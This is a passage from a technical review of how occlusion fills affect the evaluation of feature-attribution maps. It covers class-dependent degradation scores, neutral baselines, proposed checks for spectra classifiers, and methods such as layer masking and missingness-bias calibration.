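A harmful fill lowers the class probability wherever it goes, so a large drop after hiding the top-ranked readings may say little about the map. The degradation score deals with this by comparing two orders. It hides the least important readings first in one run and the most important first in the other, then averages the difference over the m steps:

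degradation score = (1/m) × Σ (probability with least important hidden first − probability with most important hidden first)

Suppose we hide three readings, one after another. If we start with the least important, the probability after each step is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If we start with the most important, it is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and the score is their average, 0.5. A score of 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the probability fell further when we hid the supposedly unimportant readings first.

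Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that averaging such scores can hide a large difference between classes. For two classes, they subtract a penalty equal to half the difference between the class averages. In their example, the score is 1 for every recording of one class and averages 0 for the other. The overall average of 0.5 looks moderately good, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

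With two equally large classes, the adjusted score always equals the lower of the two class scores, because it is their average minus half their difference. With more classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, which is much milder. If six of seven classes score 0.3 and the seventh scores 0, the average is 0.257 and the adjusted score is still 0.214, even though the test fails completely for the seventh class.

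### The same maps under six fills

Baer and colleagues applied both scores to four public datasets. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. Each Ford recording contains 500 sensor readings, and the task is to detect anomalies. The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and explained up to 300 test recordings per class with five methods: plain gradients (the sensitivity of the classifier's score to each reading), SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies), integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They then hid readings 2% at a time, up to half of each recording.

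The six main fills were zero, the average of the preceding tenth of the recording, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the reading with its sign reversed, and the recording's maximum minus the reading. The table gives the results for InceptionTime's occlusion maps. Each cell shows the average degradation score, followed by the adjusted one.

| Fill | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
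| Zero | 0.205 → −0.001 | 0.103 → 0.015 | 0.278 → 0.016 | 0.269 → 0.162 |
| Local average | 0.198 → 0.000 | 0.102 → 0.014 | 0.058 → 0.028 | 0.290 → 0.229 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.141 → 0.002 | 0.182 → 0.026 | −0.204 → −0.419 | −0.036 → −0.091 |
| Sign reversed | 0.061 → 0.000 | 0.034 → 0.005 | 0.134 → 0.008 | 0.197 → 0.122 |
| Maximum minus reading | 0.018 → 0.000 | 0.021 → 0.003 | 0.244 → 0.009 | 0.028 → −0.036 |
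| Uniform noise | 0.019 → 0.000 | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.102 → 0.008 | 0.107 → 0.022 |

The maps are the same in every row, so only the test's fill can cause the differences within a column. On Wafer, someone testing with zeros would conclude that occlusion works well, while someone testing with Gaussian noise would conclude that it ranks the readings backwards.

The zero fill gives the best average on FordA, but its adjusted score is just below 0, so the two classes must have scored about 0.41 and 0. Baer and colleagues find that the fills with the highest averages often show the largest differences between classes. This is partly a result of the arithmetic. If one class stays at 0 whatever the fill, the average and the penalty are both half of the other class's score, so they rise together. The main finding is that one class hardly responds to any of the fills.

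The probable cause is missingness bias. Suppose the network assigns every recording with many zeros to class 0. A recording already in class 0 stays there no matter what order we hide its readings in, so even a perfect map scores 0. A recording in class 1 switches early if we hide its most important readings first and late if we hide them last, so its map gets a good score.

Some of the zeros may not be caused by the fill. In a task such as detecting anomalies, a normal recording may have no particular place that makes it normal. No map could then score well on it, and the difference between the classes would be real. The scores alone are not enough to tell this apart from an effect of the fill.

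Baer and colleagues also tried nine constant fills from −2 to 2, on data rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero was often not the best. For the occlusion maps of InceptionTime on FordB, the adjusted score was −0.076 with a fill of −1, 0.015 with 0 and 0.039 with 0.5. On Wafer, it ranged from −0.423 with a fill of −1.5 to 0.056 with 1. Negative constants generally did worse than positive ones, so the networks do not respond equally to values above and below the average. This is hard to reconcile with the average being a neutral midpoint.

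### Sixteen fills and a suspicious number

An earlier comparison gives further evidence that networks put filled recordings in one class. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) tested seven explanation methods with 16 fills, nine that replaced single readings and seven that replaced whole stretches. They hid more and more of the highest-ranked readings, up to about three quarters of each recording, and counted how many predictions changed.

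Schlegel and Keim tested three datasets, and the highest share of predictions that changed was 58% on FordA, 95% on FordB and 99.8% on ElectricDevices. Baer and colleagues summarise this result as at most about 60% of predictions changing on most datasets, whatever the fill, but only the FordA figure fits that limit.

On FordA, all six methods other than occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 of the 3,601 predictions under each of the nine single-reading fills. That is 48.4%, close to the smaller class's 48.7% share of the recordings. On FordB, the usual count was 1,777 of 3,636, or 48.9%, and the smaller class makes up 48.8%. The simplest explanation is that the network assigns almost every heavily filled recording to the larger class, so the predictions change for all the recordings of one class and none of the other. In that case, the count can't be used to judge the maps. Schlegel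 and Keim suspect that their FordB network learned to recognise one class by a certain range of values and puts everything else in the other.

Which method looked best also depended on the fill. When zeros replaced single readings on FordA, occlusion came first with 2,029 changed predictions. When unusually low values replaced whole stretches, plain gradients came first with 2,088, and occlusion fell to 1,639. Occlusion may have had an advantage in the first test because Schlegel and Keim used the Captum version, which fills with zeros by default, so the map and the test would have measured nearly the same thing, the network's response to zeros.

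*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) had already pointed out that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly, like the low values in the oesophagus recordings.

### Recordings with a known answer

We can tell whether the difference between classes lies in the maps or in the test only if we know which readings a map should mark. Baer, Grau and colleagues therefore generated recordings of 150 readings each in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each recording consists of random noise plus one feature at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Within a dataset, both classes have the same kind of feature, but it is either twice as high or twice as long in class 1. The four features and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

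The researchers scored each map on how well its highest-ranked readings matched the true position of the feature, and also calculated a degradation score using zeros or Gaussian noise as the fill. The maps located the feature better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

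So the maps do differ in quality between classes, and the hiding test often favours the class with the worse maps. However, a network may not need the whole feature. It could detect a level shift from only the jump at either end, and a map that marks only the jumps would then be accurate but match the feature's position poorly. In the datasets where feature length differs between classes, the test also differed, because the researchers hid as many readings as the feature covers, 30 in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

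The fills may also be less neutral than they seem. The noise fill has the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1) as the background noise, but the researchers standardised the recordings before giving them to the network. Suppose a level shift raises 60 of a recording's 150 readings by 2 units. The recording then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If we standardise it on its own, the background moves to −0.57 and the raised stretch to 0.86. A fill of zero now lies 40% of the way up from the background to the raised stretch, so it leaves part of the feature in place and adds some of it wherever it replaces background. If the shift covers only 30 readings, zero lies 20% of the way up, so the same fill sits at a different height above the background in the two classes. The noise fill is also centred on zero, and in the first recording its standard deviation is 1.4 times that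 of the real noise.

This can't explain the whole reversal, because the datasets with sine waves show it too. A sine wave averages to about zero over the stretch it covers, so zeros do match the background there. Other researchers can now run such experiments more easily with *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package that generates recordings of this kind and tracks where the features are.

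### Why rankings of methods disagree

The fill can also change which explanation method scores best on an image classifier. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. With random noise as the fill, plain gradients scored best (20.2), followed by Kernel SHAP (23.9) and layer-wise relevance propagation (25.2). With blur, relevance propagation scored best (19.3), and the other two scored 23.0 and 24.9.

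They then looked for settings that would favour a chosen method. They allowed themselves three fills, three patch sizes and the choice of whether to rescale the maps, all common in the literature. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come out best. A researcher could do the same without intending to cheat, by trying a few standard settings and keeping the one that seems to work.

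Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, explain much of the disagreement. They ran 40 versions of the same test, combining five fills with four numbers of image segments and two networks. The fills were the average colour, patches from another photograph, a colour taken from the picture, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. Across the 40 versions, hiding the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of six explanation methods and a random map, and hiding the least important first produced 23.

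Suppose we hide segments of a picture in random order, and let R be the average probability of the original class as more of the picture is hidden. With a gentle fill, R might be 0.7. Using a good map to hide the most important segments first can then lower the average by up to 0.7, while hiding the least important first can raise it by at most 0.3. With a harsh fill and an R of 0.2, these limits become 0.2 and 0.8. A test with a small limit separates the methods poorly, so small disturbances change their order.

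R depended most on the fill. Its typical variation was 0.188 between fills, 0.074 between numbers of segments, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between segment shapes.

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains together:

(R − average with most important hidden first) + (average with least important hidden first − R)

R cancels out, leaving the difference between the two orders, as in the degradation score. Pihlgren and Främling used this measure for their RISE variants. It reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

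Baer and colleagues used the same kind of difference and still found large effects of the fill. The two results are compatible because subtracting one order from the other removes the average effect of the fill but can't create a difference when the network keeps its prediction in both orders. With 1,000 classes, a fill that favours "crossword puzzle" rarely favours the picture's class, but with two classes, a fill that favours either one favours the correct class in about half of the recordings.

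Blücher and colleagues also treat a high R as a sign of a reliable fill, and the diffusion model had the highest R. R would also be high if the diffusion model restored the hidden evidence, but some of their results suggest that this isn't the reason. In a vision transformer, R was nearly the same whether they filled the hidden segments with the diffusion model or deleted the segments' tokens, and deletion cannot restore anything.

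Their last comparison helps separate the fill's effect on the map from its effect on the test. They calculated Shapley values with different fills and tested them with the inpainting algorithm. The score was 0.47 when the map used the same fill as the test and 0.40 when it used the average colour. Relevance propagation, the best method that doesn't hide anything, scored 0.35, so Shapley values still led with the average colour, but by less. Using the same fill for the map and the test is still an unfair advantage, so a comparison should at least state both fills.

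### What an average over fills can hide

If no fill is clearly right, one could use several and average the results. To compare methods, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking them under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it requires many more classifier runs, and someone still has to decide which settings to include.

Three of Schlegel and Keim's 16 fills were zero, the average of the recording and the average of the dataset. These values are almost the same on standardised data, and on FordA they changed the same predictions to within one recording for every method. Each also had a version for whole stretches, so an average over all 16 fills would count practically the same fill six times.

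Averaging maps has the same weakness. For a linear classifier, the average of several occlusion maps equals the map produced by the average of the fills. For the third reading of the toy spectrum, the two fills give −1 and 2, which average to 0.5, the same value that a fill of 1.5 gives. Averaging therefore only replaces two arbitrary fills with a third, and the small positive result hides the disagreement about whether the reading counts for or against the class.

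An average rank can be just as misleading. A method that always comes second out of three has the same average rank as one that comes first half the time and last the other half. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' results over all datasets, relevance propagation had an average rank of 0.29 and Kernel SHAP 0.31, on a scale where lower is better. These averages are practically equal, but the standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.31, so Kernel SHAP's rank depends far more on the settings. On ImageNet, plain gradients ranked first in all four comparisons that the paper prints in full, but had the worst average rank over all settings.

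Reporting the range as well as the average would reveal such cases. For the third reading, the range of −1 to 2 shows that even the sign depends on the fill, just as the singing detector's lists of influential segments depended on it. One absurd fill can make a range very wide, so the range is more useful if every fill is a plausible blank for the data and the report names the fill that produced each end.

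An average or range over fills does not reveal differences between classes. In Baer and colleagues' tests on FordA, InceptionTime's occlusion maps had positive average scores with all six fills, from 0.018 to 0.205, but the worse class never scored above 0.002. Reporting a separate score for each class would have shown this difference without further runs of the classifier.

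## How can a fill be tested for neutrality?

A simple test of whether a fill is neutral is to run the classifier on an input made only of that fill and see whether it favours a class. Some methods use this test to choose the fill, by searching for an input for which the classifier favours no class. Trying several fills shows how much an explanation depends on the fill, but not which fill is neutral.

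### Fills that leave the classifier undecided

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises using a reference that scores near zero because the contributions in integrated gradients then account for the input's whole score. If the input scores 0.9 and the reference 0.4, the contributions account for only 0.5.

This advice suits a classifier with 1,000 classes, since nearly all of them can have a probability near zero. It doesn't suit a classifier with only two, because a reference that scores near zero for one class must score near one for the other.

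In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) define a "neutrality value" as the classifier output at which the decision people make with it changes. They used 0.5, but a clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk exceeds 0.1 would use 0.1.

Many inputs produce the same output, so Izzo and colleagues consider only those where every feature sits at a matching percentile. Suppose a classifier predicts a customer's risk of default, which rises with debt and falls with income. The search starts with the lowest debt and the highest income in the data. It then raises debt and lowers income in equal percentile steps until the predicted risk reaches 0.5. If debt is at the 70th percentile at that point, the reference combines that debt with income at the 30th percentile.

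A one-layer network always has such a reference if it can output the neutrality value and if its functions and the feature distributions are continuous. For deeper networks, the method searches backwards through the layers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Izzo and colleagues tested their reference on simulated data and on records of credit-card customers. It was the only reference for which the classifier's confidence always fell steadily to zero as they removed features. But the method guarantees that confidence ends at zero, because replacing every feature produces the reference itself, which they chose for its output of 0.5. When they retrained the networks after removing features, as in ROAR, samples from the data worked best as references on the simulated data, and their own reference worked best on the credit-card data.

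Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, searches for an input that makes all class probabilities as equal as possible. In small artificial tables where Tan knew which columns mattered, fills close to this input gave the most accurate attributions. The input was near zero for some networks, which may be why zero fills often work. When Tan shifted it away from zero, the best fill moved in the same direction.

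Equal probabilities don't always mean a lack of evidence. If 90% of the training spectra come from healthy patients, a well-calibrated classifier with no evidence should give "healthy" a probability of 90%. If it gives "healthy" only 50% for a spectrum, that spectrum must contain some evidence of disease.

### Undecided because of conflicting evidence

Absurd inputs that leave a classifier undecided are easy to find. Suppose we gradually fade a photograph of a dog into one of a car and run a dog-or-car classifier on each step. If the output changes continuously, it must pass through 50% at some point, where the picture is a double exposure with evidence for both classes.

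*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) therefore also requires that the reference resemble the data and that, of the inputs the classifier scores at 50%, it be the closest to the one being explained. The program repeatedly moves the input towards a random example of whichever class is currently less probable, taking smaller steps as the output approaches 50%. This avoids many absurd inputs, but an input between healthy and diseased tissue may still contain signs of both.

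Choosing the closest undecided input also has a strange effect on linear classifiers. If s is the score and the classifier is undecided at zero, the contribution of reading i is

s × w_i² / (sum of all squared weights)

The toy spectrum at the beginning has a score of 6 and weights of 0.5, 1, −1 and 0.25. Its second and third readings both contribute 2.6, even though their values are 5 and 1 and the third has a negative weight. The relative contributions are the same for every spectrum because they depend only on the weights. Morasso and colleagues consider all-positive contributions an advantage, but a map of them cannot show evidence against a class.

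*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), a more recent method, builds its reference input from the original image instead of choosing one in advance. It changes the image in small steps that move the class probabilities towards equality, and adds up the sensitivity of the score along the way. On six ImageNet networks, this clearly improved one measure of explanation quality and was competitive on others. But the final image may still show the original object, since small changes can be enough to make a network's class probabilities nearly equal. The method penalises rough changes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

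### Neutral alone but not beside real data

A fill can also leave the classifier undecided when it covers the whole input, yet push it towards a class when it covers only part. Suppose two peaks, A and B, are each either absent (0) or present (1), and the log-odds of disease are

3 × A × (1 − 2 × B)

Peak A is evidence for disease if B is absent and evidence against it if B is present.

| Peak A | Peak B | Log-odds | Probability of disease |
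|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 5% |

A blank spectrum gets a 50% probability of disease, so a fill of zeros passes the test. But replacing B with zeros in a spectrum that has both peaks raises the probability from 5% to 95%, because peak A without B is strong evidence for disease. If half of the spectra with peak A also have B, the average probability with B unknown is 50%.

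A fill of 0.5 for peak B would give exactly 50% here. But no real spectrum in this example has half a peak, so a neural network trained on these spectra might respond to one unpredictably.

### Testing a region against a null hypothesis

In statistics, a null hypothesis is the claim that something has no effect. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) applies this idea to occlusion. Its null hypothesis is that a region's real content scores no higher than uninformative replacements typically do.

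To test a region, they draw K random replacements that fit the visible part of the input, run the classifier on each and calculate

p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the original) / (K + 1)

With 99 replacements, p is 0.01 if none reaches the original score and 0.05 if four do. A small p-value means the original score would be surprising if the region didn't matter.

Testing many regions will produce some small p-values by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected regions that are false positives. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a threshold of i/N times the chosen limit. It selects the region with the last p-value that does not exceed its threshold, along with all regions before it.

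Suppose five regions have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70, and the limit is 20%. The thresholds are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the procedure selects the first two regions. With 100 regions and a limit of 5%, a single important region would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which requires at least 1,999 replacements.

That is too slow with a large generative model, so Burns and colleagues also propose a test with one replacement per region. If a region doesn't matter, replacing it should be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many large drops are due to chance. If replacement lowers the score by at least 0.3 for 20 regions and raises it by at least 0.3 for two, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/20, or 15%.

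Both tests assume that the replacements are uninformative and resemble real data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways. The faster test has a strict guarantee only if the differences are independent.

In simulations that set a 20% limit on the false discovery rate, the measured rate stayed below the limit in 15 of 16 cases and reached 21.2% in the other. But Burns and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could draw replacements from the exact distribution of the uninformative values.

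Burns and colleagues had no such distribution for photographs, so they used an inpainting model instead. In one picture, replacing an airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 97% to 5%. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky lowered it to 81%, and the test selected this patch as important too. They inspected the picture and found that the inpainting model had filled the patch unrealistically. A bad fill can therefore cause false discoveries even though the procedure limits those caused by chance.

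With the slightly noisy line in SpecReX, almost any drop in score would appear significant in this test, because the lines differ so little from one another. If the original spectrum scores 0.900 and 99 lines all score between 0.894 and 0.898, the p-value is 0.01, although the drop is negligible.

Later tests also depend on the replacement. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) replaces a feature throughout a test set and counts how often the prediction error grows. For a feature that doesn't matter, this should happen in at most half of the examples. If it happens in 65 out of 100, the p-value is about 0.002. *AICO* calls for a neutral reference value that keeps the input where the model is reliable. It suggests the mean for continuous features, but for yes-or-no features it uses the opposite answer, which replaces one piece of evidence with another. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti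 and colleagues, 2022) tests features of a single input and relates the results to Shapley values, but it requires the conditional distribution of the data.

### Check 1: a spectrum made only of fill

These statistical tests take the fill as given and check whether a feature matters. To test the fill, we need cases in which we already know what the classifier should do. Even then, a bad result can have several causes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that empirical tests could not separate the effects of altered data from faults in the classifier or the attribution method. Several checks with different weaknesses can narrow down the cause. Here we suggest a sequence of five checks for classifiers of spectra. Parts of the checks come from published studies, but the sequence and the criteria for passing are new.

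The first check uses the idea of an undecided output, from Izzo and colleagues and from Tan, to test an existing fill rather than to find one. It replaces each of 100 test spectra entirely with the fill and records the class probabilities. If the fill is a line with noise, the line runs from one end of each spectrum to the other.

The expected result depends on whether the classifier has a class for blanks. If it does, the classifier should assign the fill to that class. Otherwise, the output should be close to the class frequencies in the training data or to the decision threshold, and the tester should choose between these beforehand. Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, included a "dust-bin" class for blanks when they trained a network to detect DNA in laboratory mixtures. They made its examples from the spectrum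 of an empty steel slide, with added noise, small shifts and random peaks.

If 95 of the 100 filled spectra receive the same disease label, the fill favours that class for this classifier. The cause may be the shape of the fill, or the classifier may have no suitable label for a blank spectrum. This check would miss the problem with peaks A and B, because it never places the fill beside real data. It would help to repeat the check with random parts of each spectrum filled and calculate the missingness bias, although some of the drift may come from lost evidence.

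### Check 2: a region that carries no information

The second check, a new suggestion, tests the fill on a region that we know to be uninformative. This reverses the test by Burns and colleagues, who assume that the fill is uninformative and test the region.

In simulated spectra, a fill can be tested on a stretch where all classes have the same background and no peaks. Regenerating the noise in that stretch 99 times shows how much the score normally varies, and inserting the fill 99 times shows how much the fill changes it. If new noise changes the score by at most 0.02 but the fill lowers it by 0.10, the fill has probably added something, such as a step at the edge or an unusually smooth stretch. The patch of sky beside the airship is an accidental example of this failure.

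The classifier may also have learned to use the stretch by mistake, for instance because of a chance pattern in the training data. This explanation would be less likely if the check gave the same result with a second classifier trained on new simulated spectra.

A fill that changes nothing passes this check, so the check cannot show whether a fill removes a peak. It also misses faults that occur only when a cut falls on the side of a peak. Filling a region that does contain evidence can reveal some of these faults. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a satellite-image example in which a black rectangle over part of the farmland raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

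### Check 3: real blank measurements

A third check, also a new suggestion, is to compare the fill with recordings of an empty slide made with the same instrument, laser power and exposure time as the samples. One comparison, after the same preprocessing of both, covers their slope, noise and differences between neighbouring readings. Another inserts stretches of both into the same test spectra, matched to the level of the surrounding background, and compares the classifier's outputs.

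A fill can look similar to a real blank and still affect the classifier differently, so the outputs need to be compared. Qin (2026), in *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance*, gives the example of a weak, narrow band that distinguishes two kinds of bacteria. Changing this band hardly affects the mean squared error between two spectra but can ruin the classification, while a broad change in the background may greatly increase the error but hardly affect the classification.

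Qin altered real Raman spectra in five ways and at eight strengths, and compared twelve other measures of spectral quality with mean squared error. For a bacterial classifier trained on unaltered spectra, a measure of how far intensity has to move along the spectrum tracked the loss of accuracy better than mean squared error did. Mean squared error did better after Qin retrained the classifier on altered spectra. For identifying minerals, none of the twelve measures clearly did better than mean squared error.

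A fill that differs from a real blank in noise or slope is a poor imitation of the instrument's output. A network trained to detect filled readings could find subtler differences. But even a perfect imitation can be evidence for a class. For example, a quiet chin-muscle signal can indicate REM sleep. A fill that matches an empty slide can also look out of place in a tissue spectrum, because an empty slide lacks the fluorescence of tissue.

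### Check 4: only the fill changes

The fourth check uses simulated spectra with known peaks, as in the first study of SpecReX. The fill changes while the classifier, spectra, cuts and random seeds stay the same. In their 2026 study of Spec-ReX, the successor to SpecReX, Blake and colleagues compared the standard fill with a straight line, the mean and the minimum. The standard fill is a quadratic curve with adjustable noise.

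Spec-ReX was tested on mixtures of library spectra of pure biochemicals, with one, two or three artificial peaks added to three of the four classes. The network was 99.9% accurate. Spec-ReX placed 56% of its attribution on the added peaks, compared with 26% for the next best method. This compares whole explanation methods, so it doesn't show how much the fill curve contributed.

If one fill leads to the right peak and another doesn't, the fill must cause the difference, because nothing else has changed. If every fill misses a peak, the network may not use that peak. For example, it might recognise the class with three added peaks from just one of them.

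A stricter version, which is a new suggestion, generates each spectrum twice with the same background and noise, once with the peak and once without. The spectrum without the peak shows exactly what a blank should look like. Suppose the spectrum scores 0.95 with the peak and 0.40 without it. If filling with a straight line gives 0.55 and filling with zeros gives 0.10, the line is closer to the correct value, even though zeros lower the score more. This version can also detect a fill that leaves part of the peak in place, which the second check cannot.

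*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also compared fills against a known answer, using a decision tree it built for handwritten digits, whose structure gives the correct Shapley values. The paper's own learned fills gave more accurate values than the others it tested.

The known answer must not come from occlusion. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) altered frequency bands in machine sounds to find which ones a classifier used, then compared explanation methods with the result. Occlusion did best, partly because it works much like the test. This check also misses any fault that the simulation shares with the fill, such as the Gaussian noise in the first study of SpecReX.

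### Check 5: rankings from several fills

The last check needs no known answer, so it also works on real spectra. It involves explaining the same spectra with several fills, ranking the regions in each map by importance, and calculating Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Disagreement is a warning, as in earlier comparisons, but this check should compare the regions within a map rather than the scores of explanation methods.

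The scores that explanation methods get on a deletion test can be misleading evidence of whether a fill is neutral. Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, occlusion and integrated gradients get the best possible score when the test fills with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when the test fills with uniform noise. Changing the fill therefore changes the ranking of the methods, even if their maps stay the same.

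The fills should have different weaknesses. Tokas and colleagues selected their seven image fills partly for this reason. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve reference inputs and shows that agreement among similar ones may mean little. On one network, five kinds of constant colour gave deletion scores from 0.537 to 0.538, while rearranging pixels within small windows gave 0.659. The effects also differed between networks, so a result for one classifier may not hold for another.

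If the rankings differ, at least some of the conclusions depend on the fill. This doesn't show which fill is at fault, and a blank and a conditional fill may give different rankings because they test different things. Matching rankings don't prove that the fills are neutral either. If a classifier treats any smooth stretch as a sign of disease, a straight line and a curve may produce the same ranking and the same error.

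## Can the classifier be changed instead of the fill?

Fills cause problems largely because most classifiers were trained only on complete inputs. We can instead make the classifier handle missing parts by training it on inputs with parts hidden, having it skip the hidden parts, masking them inside the network, or correcting its outputs afterwards. The main objection to all four is that the explanation may then describe a different classifier from the one in use.

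### Training on inputs with parts hidden

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained text classifiers on both complete and incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its tokens hidden at random.

They argue for this with an example. Suppose we train BERT, a pretrained language network, to classify single words as positive or negative, and explain its predictions by replacing the word with a special mask token. Every explanation then compares the word's score with the mask token's score. But the mask token never appeared in this training, so its score depends largely on things like the random starting weights. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the classifier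 learned from the data.

The extra training lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also reduced the accuracy lost from hiding tokens by up to 22.9 points, and it hardly mattered any more which fill Hase and colleagues used. Before the extra training, fills drawn from a language model, which are conditional fills, were often more than 10 points worse than the best alternative.

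Training doesn't remove mask leakage, however. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the ResNet-50 trained with grey patches still used the outline of the hidden object to recognise classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

Retraining can also change which evidence the classifier uses. In the earlier example, a classifier of spectra relies only on peak A, and 95% of spectra with peak B also contain A. Suppose its scores are accurate, and 90% of patients with peak A have the disease, as do 10% of those without it. If we retrain the classifier on spectra with A hidden, it learns to predict an 86% chance of disease from B, a peak that the original ignored. Hiding A in a spectrum with both peaks then lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.86, the same drop as with a perfect conditional fill.

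This assumes that the classifier can distinguish a hidden peak from an absent one. Suppose we train on every spectrum twice, once intact and once with A replaced by a perfect blank. Of 100 intact spectra with peak B, five lack A, and 10% of those five come from patients with the disease. All 100 filled copies also lack A, but 86% of them come from patients with the disease. For a spectrum with B but no A, the classifier can do no better than predict the average over these 105 cases, which is an 82% probability of disease. The correct probability for a real patient with B but no A is 10%. A fill that looks exactly like an empty stretch may therefore work well for occlusion but badly for retraining, where the classifier needs to recognise which parts are hidden.

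### Skipping the hidden patches

A vision transformer can drop the tokens of hidden patches because its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of whichever tokens are present. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we drop the third, the other two weights rise to 0.625 and 0.375, so they still add up to one.

Jain and colleagues also retrained their vision transformer with half of the tokens dropped, and its behaviour hardly changed. They conclude that one can explain the original transformer without a retrained substitute. ResNet-50 did need retraining. Hiding the squares that LIME ranked highest for that network changed its predictions faster than hiding squares ranked for a different network, but only after the retraining.

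Each token represents a whole square of the image, so the region removed by skipping tokens cannot follow the outline of an object. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so a network could in principle infer the shape of the hole.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed "layer masking" to do something similar for convolutional networks without changing any weights. Before each layer, the method sets the hidden positions to zero, then fills those near the border with the average of their visible neighbours, far enough inwards for the layer's filters. After the layer runs, an output position counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and the method hides the rest again before the next layer. Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, the method divides by the visible share so that a large hole doesn't shrink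 the result.

With filters three positions wide, each layer shrinks the hole by one position on each side, so a hole ten positions wide closes after five layers. From then on, the network treats values derived from the surroundings as if they were visible input. Layer masking therefore resembles an interpolated fill, except that the interpolation happens inside the network.

With random squares hidden, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 0.577 using layer masking and 0.240 using grey. With irregular segments hidden, it was 0.551 and 0.463. Layer masking also improved LIME's maps. The test hid the 20 highest-ranked squares of each picture with grey and measured how many pictures the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a better map. The network still classified 70% of pictures correctly for maps made with black, 61% for grey and 33% for layer masking. This is fairly strong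 evidence for layer masking, because a test that fills with grey should favour the maps made with grey.

Layer masking suits layers in which each output depends on a small neighbourhood of inputs. It would not directly fit the networks in the first study of SpecReX, whose LSTM layers carry information along the whole spectrum.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Shailesh Sridhar, Anton Xue and Eric Wong correct the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. In one example, a vision transformer correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor" but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided hiding the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be.

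Their method, MCal, takes the list z of logits for a filled input and computes

corrected scores = W × z + b

where W is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. Suppose a filled scan has a score of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumor", which gives "healthy" a probability of 73%. If W leaves the scores as they are and b adds 2 to "tumor", the scores become 2 and 3, and "tumor" gets 73%. A filled scan with scores of 4 and 1 moves to 4 and 3 and remains "healthy".

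To find W and b, MCal uses pairs of a clean input and a filled copy. For each pair, it takes the class c that the classifier predicts for the clean input and calculates the loss

−ln(corrected probability of c) = ln(Σ exp(s_k)) − s_c

where s_k is the corrected score for class k. If the clean scan was "tumor", the correction above lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.31. MCal then adjusts W and b to make the average loss as small as possible.

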